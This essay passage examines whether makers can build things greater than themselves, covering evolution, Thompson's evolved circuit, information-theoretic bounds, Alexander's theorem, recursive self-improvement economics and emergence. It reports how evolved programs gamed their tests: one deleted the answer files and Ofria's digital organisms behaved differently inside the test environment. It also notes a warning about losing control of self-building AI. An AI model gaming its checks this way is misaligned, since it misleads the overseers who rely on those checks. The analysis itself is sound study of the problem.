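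Ashby remarked that he could equally well have compared his machine to Darwinian evolution, since the two processes have the same form. In nature, nobody chooses the test. Organisms reproduce with small variations, some leave more offspring than others, and the features that helped them do so become more common. Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness, which means it requires neither DNA nor anyone who understands the process.

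Dennett liked to make the point by quoting Robert Beverley MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin. MacKenzie complained in 1868 that, according to Darwin, in order to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" that put absolute ignorance in the place of absolute wisdom. Dennett replied that MacKenzie had summarised Darwin's discovery excellently and was wrong only to think it absurd. He saw the same inversion in Turing's work. Before Turing, "computers" were people who did sums for a living and had to understand arithmetic, but Turing showed that a machine could do the sums without that understanding.

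Proclus assumed that whatever is excellent must come from something more excellent. If eyes and wings arose by natural selection, as the evidence overwhelmingly indicates, then his assumption is false as a general rule about causes. Descartes's principle can be kept, but only by counting more causes, as in the case of the flies. The total cause of an eye would then include every environment in which the animal's ancestors lived or died.

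Kelly complained that biologists can explain how evolution produced minds but not why it should have produced them at all. Ashby's arithmetic gives part of the reason. If organisms were like the silent lock, where every combination but one is equally useless, a few billion years would have been far too short. Evolution works because a slightly altered organism is usually about as good as its parent and occasionally a little better. Ashby noted that evolution would have gone far more slowly if such continuity had been rare in nature, but his argument doesn't explain why continuity is common.

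Organisms are not artefacts, because no one made them on purpose, so natural selection is not quite the example we need. An engineer who evolves a design does have a purpose, and expresses it in the test used to select among candidates, but leaves the design itself to variation and selection.

### A circuit that nobody drew

Adrian Thompson used selection to design a circuit on a real electronic chip at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the result in unusual detail. He used a ten-by-ten corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections an engineer can change from an ordinary computer. A string of 1,800 binary digits specified what each of the 100 cells did and which of its neighbours it took input from.

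Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Its output should go to one voltage when it received a square wave of 1 kilohertz and to another when it received one of 10 kilohertz. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but he did not allow a clock or any component outside the chip. Each cell on the chip responds within a few nanoseconds, and the waves are about five orders of magnitude slower, so the circuit had to produce a long delay from very fast parts, which many people thought was impossible.

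The procedure went as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 digits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score depended on how far the average output for one tone differed from the average output for the other.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings from the current generation, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents and an average of 2.7 mutations each.
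4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

Each test took about five seconds, and the whole experiment took two or three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. The best of the original 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the output was a strange waveform that, Thompson wrote, would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the circuit appeared to work perfectly, and the last stray spikes vanished around generation 4,100. The computer had tested roughly 250,000 of the approximately 10⁵⁴² possible strings of 1,800 digits.

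Thompson's main contribution was the test, which took him more than one attempt. In earlier experiments, the test recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1. Those experiments failed because an almost useless circuit that was slightly better than its rivals scored no higher than they did. The later, graded test also needed adjusting, because circuits that merely passed the input to the output could earn a small score and displace all the others.

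To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held the cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still performed as well as before. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. He suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not claim to know which.

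Thompson's circuit was a little less fragile than Lehman and colleagues imply. They write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory and relied on some subtle electromagnetic coupling, but Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range that the population had been exposed to. It began to falter for one of the tones when he heated it to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he moved the final population to a different part of the chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another circuit from the same population came within 0.1 per cent of perfection, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

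Thompson had not foreseen this circuit, and he could not fully explain it even after it had evolved. He gave a good reason why engineers miss such designs. To keep a circuit intelligible, they divide it into modules and limit how the modules can affect one another. Otherwise they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution that tests candidate circuits on the chip needs no such limits, because nobody has to understand a circuit to score it.

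It is less clear whether the circuit was superior in performance. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that it used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but he conceded that "genius designers" could always challenge such a claim, and he did not run a contest against any. The result also did not quickly change how engineers work. Later chips stored their settings in undocumented formats, and researchers largely gave up evolving circuits at this level of detail. Free software tools have since made the formats accessible again, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* presents a new evolved tone discriminator.

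### Designs that pass the test

A designer who specifies only the test may get a solution he had thought impossible. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury, such as a broken leg. The team first used simulated evolution to assemble a large repertoire of gaits. They classified each gait by the fraction of time that each foot spent on the ground, and the algorithm searched for the fastest gait in every class. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the algorithm found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. By drawing on the full repertoire, the damaged robot could find a workable gait in under two minutes.

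Selection can also produce something that passes the test but doesn't do what anyone wanted. A program called GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and it scores each altered version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved version passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all the other programs received perfect scores.

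Ashby's specification for a better society has gaps of the same kind. A government could get unemployment below 100,000 by deporting the unemployed.

The elbow-walking robot and the empty list both came about because they scored well on a test that people had written. We call the first an invention and the second a cheat because of what those people wanted, which the algorithm had no access to. Some cases are hard to classify. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost marks if they stepped off it, but they could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected the best organism to take one step too many, but one evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues count this as an elegant solution, and it is one if the trail always has the same length. If the researchers had wanted organisms that could follow any trail,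 they would have called it a flaw in the experiment.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good design when nobody has checked anything else. One evolved lens system met every formal requirement and beat two published designs by a factor of two, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

We can't infer from these stories how often evolved designs exploit their tests, because the editors chose the most striking from 90 submissions. But the editors say that the most common surprises in digital evolution probably come from a gap between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Usually someone notices the gap and rewrites the test, but the new test can have gaps too. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his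 system measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria randomised the inputs. Organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

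## What information theory and logic rule out

Bigelow and Wiesner relied on a general result of information theory when they objected that randomness adds no information to Ashby's machine. A related result limits what a computer program can produce. Together, the two results look like a modern version of the claim that a maker cannot give what it lacks, but unlike Descartes's principle, they are mathematically proven.

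### Two bounds on what a process can add

Let W be some fact about the world, X what a maker has observed of it, and Y a machine that the maker builds from X alone. The *data-processing inequality* is:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W) is the mutual information between X and W, the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Processing X into Y cannot make Y more informative about W than X was. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if the camera recorded no difference between an 8 and a B, the software's choice between them is a guess.

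The other bound concerns single objects rather than averages. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. For any program that runs on an input and halts:

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + a constant

The shortest descriptions of a program and its input, plus a fixed instruction to run the program on that input, together form a description of the output.

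Under these two bounds, a thousand-bit program with no input cannot print the telephone directory, and a machine with no data about a coin toss cannot report how the coin landed. An artefact that knows more facts about the world than its makers did must have got the extra facts from somewhere. But many artefacts get new data after they are built, as the machine in the last section got 13.3 bits from the lock it opened. Y then does not come from X alone, so the first bound does not apply.

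A chess program is a harder case, because it can improve without observing anything except its own games. But even perfect play is within the bounds. A program could list every legal move, every reply, and so on until each game ended, mark the results, and then work backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best option. A programmer who plays chess badly can write this program in a few pages. A table of the best move in every position would be astronomically long, but those few pages describe it completely, so its K is no greater than their length.

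The author lacks computing time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. A machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁹⁴ years. A better program would examine each position only once, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, which would still take the same machine over 20 million times the age of the universe. The method works on small enough problems. Computers have solved noughts and crosses this way, and chess players consult tables of perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces.

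The data-processing inequality sets no limit on chess skill either. The rules of chess determine the best move, so someone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about it in Shannon's sense. By this measure, a beginner who has just read the rules has as much information about the best move as a grandmaster. Since the measure doesn't distinguish the two players, it can't show that a beginner is unable to build a player as strong as a grandmaster.

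### What computation adds

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that, unlike older measures, takes computing time into account. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure are short, yet the trained network fills megabytes and plays at a superhuman level. By the older measures, the network contains almost no information that was not already in the short program. Finzi and colleagues reply that, for anyone with limited computing power, having the program is quite different from having the network it produces after thousands of hours on specialised chips.

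Their measure, *epiplexity*, depends on a time limit T. Consider every program P that can, within that limit, generate datasets and assign a probability to any given one. For data X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best model that the observer can afford to run. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures whatever still looks random to that observer.

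A string that alternates 0 and 1 has low epiplexity because a tiny model can predict it. Coin tosses also have low epiplexity, because no model helps predict them. English text has more, because longer models capture more of its regularities.

Computation can increase either quantity. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could treat the output as k bits of information, but to a fast program it looks like almost n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly n − k bits if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe. But the gain is all noise, and the epiplexity hardly changes.

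Their evidence about structure comes from experiments. One used a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule that computes each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They filled the row at random, applied the rule four times, and trained a neural network to predict the final row from the starting row. They hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network, varying h from 0 to 5.

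The program that generated the data only ran the rule forwards. To predict well, the network also had to work backwards, using the part of the final row it had already seen to narrow down the hidden cells. With h hidden cells there are 2ʰ possibilities (32 for five cells), and the ideal predictor is left with h bits of uncertainty. The trained networks reached this minimum. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were testing every possibility, and measured epiplexity also rose. The networks had evidently learned a kind of inference that the program never performed.

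None of this contradicts the older bounds, because epiplexity measures something else. It also has limits of its own:

- The theorem about generators concerns noise. For structure, Finzi and colleagues prove only that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is very slow. They think it likely that a program's output can have epiplexity far beyond the program's own length, but they have not proved it.
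- Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their quicker method typically gives a figure several times higher than their more rigorous one, though the two usually rank datasets in a similar order.
- More computing power can make epiplexity fall. In an experiment with a different cellular rule, networks learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts until they had enough computation to apply the rule step by step, at which point a short model was enough.
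- Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, whether or not the structure is useful. Two networks trained on the same online chess games, one given the moves before the final position and the other the reverse. The second absorbed more structure and was better at judging positions, but it was no better at solving puzzles.

So a high epiplexity doesn't show that a machine outperforms anyone. The results do undermine the argument that a short program can't contain anything worth learning, since that is true only for an observer with unlimited time.

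### Alexander's theorem

A theorem in logic comes closer to what Proclus claimed. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs that can attempt any reasonable well-defined task. He argues that if a truthful AGI creates another truthful AGI, and knows the child's code and that the child is truthful, the parent ranks above the child on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge.

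The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2 and ω². Alexander represents ordinals by small computer programs that print other programs:

- `End` stops without printing anything. Its rank is 0.
- `Print('End')` prints the first program. Its rank is 1.
- `Print('Print('End')')` prints the second program. Its rank is 2.
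- A program that loops forever, printing each program in this series in turn, has rank ω.
- A program that prints that looping program has rank ω + 1.

He calls such programs *notations*. They form the smallest set that contains every program whose outputs all belong to the set. A notation's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program it prints. An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program it *knows* to be a notation.

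Anyone who has seen the step from rank ω to ω + 1 can repeat it indefinitely, but reaching ω·2 takes a new idea, and so does reaching ω². No program can print all the notations and nothing else, because such a program would itself be a notation and would have to rank above itself. Alexander doesn't claim that the score is the one true measure of intelligence, and he suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it.

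Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a formal proof. Informally, for a parent X and a child Y, it goes like this:

1. Suppose someone told Y to spend eternity listing the notations it knows. Y is a computer program, so some program P prints exactly that list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write P by pasting Y's code into a simulator. X does not have to run it.
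3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
4. By definition, P is therefore also a notation, and X knows this.
5. P's rank is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is Y's score. X's score is greater than the rank of any notation X knows, so it is greater than Y's.

A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so Alexander concludes that there cannot be an endless line of AGIs in which each alone creates the next and knows the next one's code and truthfulness. (The paper's title comes from the Knight-Darwin Law, the principle that no line of organisms can continue indefinitely with only one parent in each generation.) But a decreasing sequence can have any finite length. A parent with score ω could have a child with score one trillion, followed by a trillion more generations, so the theorem sets no practical limit on the number of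 generations.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that an AGI knows everything it would ever list, given eternity, and every logical consequence of what it knows. On this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows the best move in every position. This leaves out limits on computing time, which are the main reason a programmer loses to his own chess program. Alexander accepts that a child may be much faster than its parent and better at solving problems in practice. Such a child would outperform its parent at nearly any task with a time limit, despite its lower score.

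The 2019 paper quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who remarked that a creator must know everything about his creature, since he gave it every property it has. That is true of a creator who sees every consequence of what he makes, but people don't, as Turing had already pointed out in his reply to Lovelace.

The assumption that the parent knows its child is truthful is also a strong one. Logicians have shown that an idealised truthful machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. It can print a copy of itself with the same score, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful.

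A lone parent can even create a child that outranks it. Suppose X prints a copy of its own code and adds the axiom "Everything that this original program asserts is true." If X is truthful, the axiom is true, and the child is truthful too. The child knows X's code and X's truthfulness, so by Alexander's theorem it ranks above X. X cannot prove that the axiom is safe, but it can still add it, so the theorem does not rule out a superior child if the creator is willing to make something it cannot certify.

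Alexander discusses another exception, joint creation. Suppose two AGIs each write half of a child's code, keep their halves secret from each other, and trust each other's work. Neither knows the whole code, so the proof does not show that either ranks above the child. But if both came from a single ancestor that could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, that ancestor must rank above the child. Human engineers are often in a similar position to the two AGIs, since few know all the code in a large system.

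A child may also learn things after its creation. Alexander answers that at any moment the child will have made only finitely many observations, and that we could tell the parent what they were before comparing the two. But the parent then has the child's observations as well as its own knowledge, so the comparison does not show that the child is still below the parent as it was when it created the child.

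The theorem does not seem to apply to today's trained AI models, because they sometimes assert falsehoods. They are therefore not truthful agents, and their makers could not certify them as such. The makers do have the code in the required sense, since the proof needs only a copy to paste, and they have the file of numbers that training produced and the software that runs it. The theorem doesn't imply that these models must be worse than their makers at mathematics, or that they could be better.

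Alexander's theorem might apply to a system that asserts a mathematical statement only when a separate program has checked a proof of it. A mathematician who knows the system's code, and knows that the checker and its axioms are sound, would meet the theorem's conditions if we idealised her as Alexander does. With unlimited time, she could know everything the system would ever prove and more. During her actual career, the system might still prove many theorems that she would never have found. In a 2019 paper, Alexander took his result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, but the result would be compatible with an explosion in what machines can do within a week.

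### How an automaton can build a more complicated one

Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods they have given rise to much more complicated ones. The mathematician John von Neumann began with a contrary intuition about automata, much like that of Proclus. In a 1948 lecture, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he observed that an automaton that builds another seems to need both a full description of its product and the machinery to carry it out. The parent would then have to be more complicated than the child, and each generation would be simpler than the last.

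Von Neumann's solution was an automaton with three parts, which works from a store of components:

- A constructor reads a tape and builds whatever the tape describes.
- A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and inserts the new tape into the new automaton.

The three parts together make up a machine, D. If the tape describes D, then D with its tape builds another D and gives it a copy of the tape, so it has reproduced. Because the copier copies the tape directly, the tape does not need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a further description, and so on forever. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, as instructions to follow and as something to copy.

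Suppose the tape instead describes both D and another machine, F, such as a chess computer. The parent, which consists of D and the tape, then produces a child that consists of D, F and the tape. The child is more complicated by any count of working parts, and it can do something its parent could not.

This is consistent with the bound on K, because the description of F was already on the parent's tape. The growth also stops after one step, because every later generation will consist of D, F and the same tape. Complexity can keep growing only if the tape changes. Von Neumann noted that a random change in the part that describes F would pass to all later generations, whereas a change to D would usually prevent reproduction. Selection of the kind Ashby described can then preserve the useful changes.

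Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals or better. He admitted that his notion of complication was vague and did not say exactly where the threshold lies. His construction is also compatible with Alexander's theorem, because the constructor follows its tape without knowing whether the child will be truthful. It would build a theorem-prover with a much higher score than its own if the tape described one.

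### Machines that improve machines

Neither theorem prevents a machine from designing a better machine, or that machine from designing a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

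The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in 2010. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at building such machines. It could therefore build one more intelligent than itself, and that machine could do the same. He allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop might interrupt the sequence. The argument also needs the premise that each gain in intelligence improves the ability to design intelligent machines by at least the same proportion.

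If this premise is false, every machine could design a better one without any explosion. Suppose we can measure intelligence on a scale where percentages make sense. Suppose also that the second machine is 20 per cent better than the first and each later gain is four-fifths of the one before, so that the third machine is 16 per cent better than the second, the fourth 12.8 per cent better than the third, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but would never reach 2.6 times the first machine's level.

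In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out whether returns in AI research are high enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computer chips stop growing. They point out that Good's conclusion does not follow automatically even if AI can do all the research, because new ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

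Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

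Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year recently. This suggests that effort has to triple each time efficiency does just to keep progress going at the same rate. Tripling efficiency also adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their estimate, each point has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent, so seven points raise it a little less than twofold. Better AI therefore supplies part of the threefold increase in effort, and the rest has to come from more people and chips. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15 per cent.

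Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it is sensitive to its inputs. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. If that estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

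The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain, since it rests largely on reports of how much AI helps engineers. In one survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the AI company Anthropic reported about four times for one of its models. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this doesn't measure how many discoveries they made.

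Another method in the same paper suggests a lower figure. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by between 0.15 and 0.3. That share would have to be between 30 and 60 per cent to give 9 per cent, and at least 50 per cent to give 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the share but think it is probably still low.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code on their own. That spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 a day by late August. The increase shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but not how much faster the agents help them make discoveries.

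Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay so. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Even if AI supplied unlimited ideas, the company would still need chips to test them. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two steps in training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and can fall no further until someone improves the other step. Progress would surge and then slow. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) develops a related idea, that AI agents have so far found the easiest improvements in AI research. If so, their early successes may be a poor guide to their later contributions.

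We can't settle the matter by looking at how fast AI is improving, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, which grows when each case causes more than one new case. In its model, improvements can begin to amplify themselves before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid without this amplification, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

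In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose". They find none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, and that how people secure and monitor them would then matter much more. Such systems would not have to satisfy Alexander's conditions. A developer under competitive pressure may well let an AI build a successor that neither the developer nor the AI can certify.

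## Emergent properties and what they explain

Kelly wondered where the extra would come from if a lesser thing made a greater one. Emergence sounds like an answer. Chalmers (1990) wrote in *Thoughts on emergence* that it feels like getting something for nothing, because "something stupid buys you something smart". An example small enough to work by hand shows how much emergence actually adds to what was put in.

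### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, all the cells change together by one rule:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

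One pattern of five live cells, the glider, changes like this (O marks a live cell):

```
time 0    time 1    time 2    time 3    time 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

At time 0, the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have only one live neighbour, so both die. The other three have two or three and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one just above the bottom-left cell and one just below the middle of the bottom row. At each later step, two more cells die and two more come alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right. No cell has moved, and the rule does not include any terms for shapes or motion.

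People have built much larger machines from gliders. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes "guns", which send out a new glider at regular intervals, and "eaters", which destroy any glider that hits them. Together they can act as a computer's logic gates, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap in the stream for 0. If a gun fires across an incoming stream and gliders destroy each other when they meet, the gun's gliders get through only where the incoming stream has gaps. The output is then 1 only where the input was 0, which makes a NOT gate. Conway proved that people could assemble such gates into a machine that can run any computer program. A big enough pattern could therefore play chess better than Conway, though someone would have to supply the program and lay out the pattern.

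Conway wrote the rule and knew it completely, but he did not know what it would produce. Martin Gardner, who introduced the game in *Scientific American* in October 1970, reported that Conway had experimented for a long time to find a rule that made the behaviour of populations unpredictable. By then Conway knew about gliders, but he conjectured that no pattern could grow forever, and he offered $50 to anyone who could prove or disprove this by the end of the year. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money with the first glider gun, which disproved the conjecture by producing gliders without end.

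Conway also did not know what became of the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, which spreads chaotically and produces gliders. He had followed it for 460 steps without seeing it settle. It settles after 1,103 steps, and Bedau knows of no way to discover this except by running it. Conway could not have had a general method for answering such questions, because Life can imitate any computer. A method for determining whether any given pattern settles could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Turing had proved that no method can do this for every program.

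### Weak and strong emergence

In Bedau's definition of *weak* emergence, the need for simulation comes from the system, not from limits on anyone's intelligence. Even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau does, for anything unexpected given the underlying rules. The two definitions give different results for a lone glider. Four steps of arithmetic are enough to predict its behaviour forever, so Bedau thinks nobody needs a simulation to know what it will do. Chalmers treats gliders as a clear case of weak emergence because someone who had read only the rule would probably not expect them.

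Bedau concedes that nobody has proved there is no shortcut for predicting what the R pentomino does. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also reports the objection that a definition based on what people cannot derive can describe only the limits of knowledge. The dispute matters to metaphysics but hardly to engineers, because on either reading people have to run the system to learn what it does, and its makers can easily fail to foresee what it will do.

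Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of *strong* emergence, where deduction from the parts fails even in principle. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. If he is right, physics needs extra laws to connect brains with experience. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also thinks it has been of no use in science, since its defenders keep citing the same few papers, which were about 25 years old when he wrote.

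Strong emergence isn't needed to explain how a program outplays its programmers. If a chess program's moves were strongly emergent, nobody could work them out from the code, but the computer works them out from the code in every game. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) claims that even Conway's Game of Life contains strong emergence, because a model based on the cells' rule failed to predict large-scale behaviour, while models fitted to the results of simulations succeeded. By Chalmers's definition this is still weak emergence, because the simulations derived the large-scale behaviour from the rule.

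### Why emergent properties are not always improvements

A traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The jam is as good an example of emergence as a glider, but it benefits nobody. Chalmers credits Douglas Hofstadter with another example, an operating system that begins to overload at around 35 users although that number appears nowhere in its design.

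In his 1990 post, Chalmers suggested that emergence is relative to design, and that a system has emergent properties when it has interesting properties that its designer did not aim for. This is close to saying that the designer did not foresee them, but a designer can foresee a property without aiming for it, as car makers do with exhaust fumes. An unintended or unforeseen property need not be useful. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" and that most instances are uninteresting.

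So when an emergent property is useful, something other than its emergence has to explain why. Bedau illustrates this with a computer model, designed by Norman Packard, in which simple agents roam a grid in search of resources. Genes determine how an agent responds to what it senses, and in one version an extra gene sets how often the behavioural genes of the agent's offspring mutate. When the experimenters let this extra gene drift at random, the population's mutation rates showed no consistent trend. When selection acted on it, the rates fell to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and the agents left fewer resources uneaten.

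In a further run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at once. Uneaten resources piled up, and mutation rates rose while the population found new ways to feed itself. Resource levels and mutation rates then returned to what they had been before. The outcome was weakly emergent with or without selection, because nobody could tell what the population would do until they ran the model. But the mutation rates suited the agents' needs only under selection.

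Training plays the same part in a neural network. Chalmers pointed out that people design such networks only at a low level and hope that complex abilities will emerge, whereas with a conventional program "you only get out what you put in". That hope would be foolish if training did not reward the network for doing something well.

### The jump that scoring can produce

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. As models grow, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly and fairly predictably.

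Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that did not seem to improve predictably with model size. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, models scored no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

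One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without a major change of architecture.

The best-known jump in ability was in arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites the figures for three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

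In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the score counts only answers with every step right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

Suppose a task has ten steps, and each model in a series is 10 percentage points better at a single step than the one before:

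| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last column shows that the models improve steadily, although the middle column alone shows almost nothing and then a leap. A short test exaggerates this effect. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero and so appearing to lack the ability altogether.

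We can do the same calculation in reverse for the addition figures. If we treat each answer as three digits and take cube roots, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting a single digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. The first gain came from roughly doubling the model's size and the second from nearly four more doublings, so single-digit accuracy rose less per doubling the second time. This check is rough because it assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, and a mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong too.

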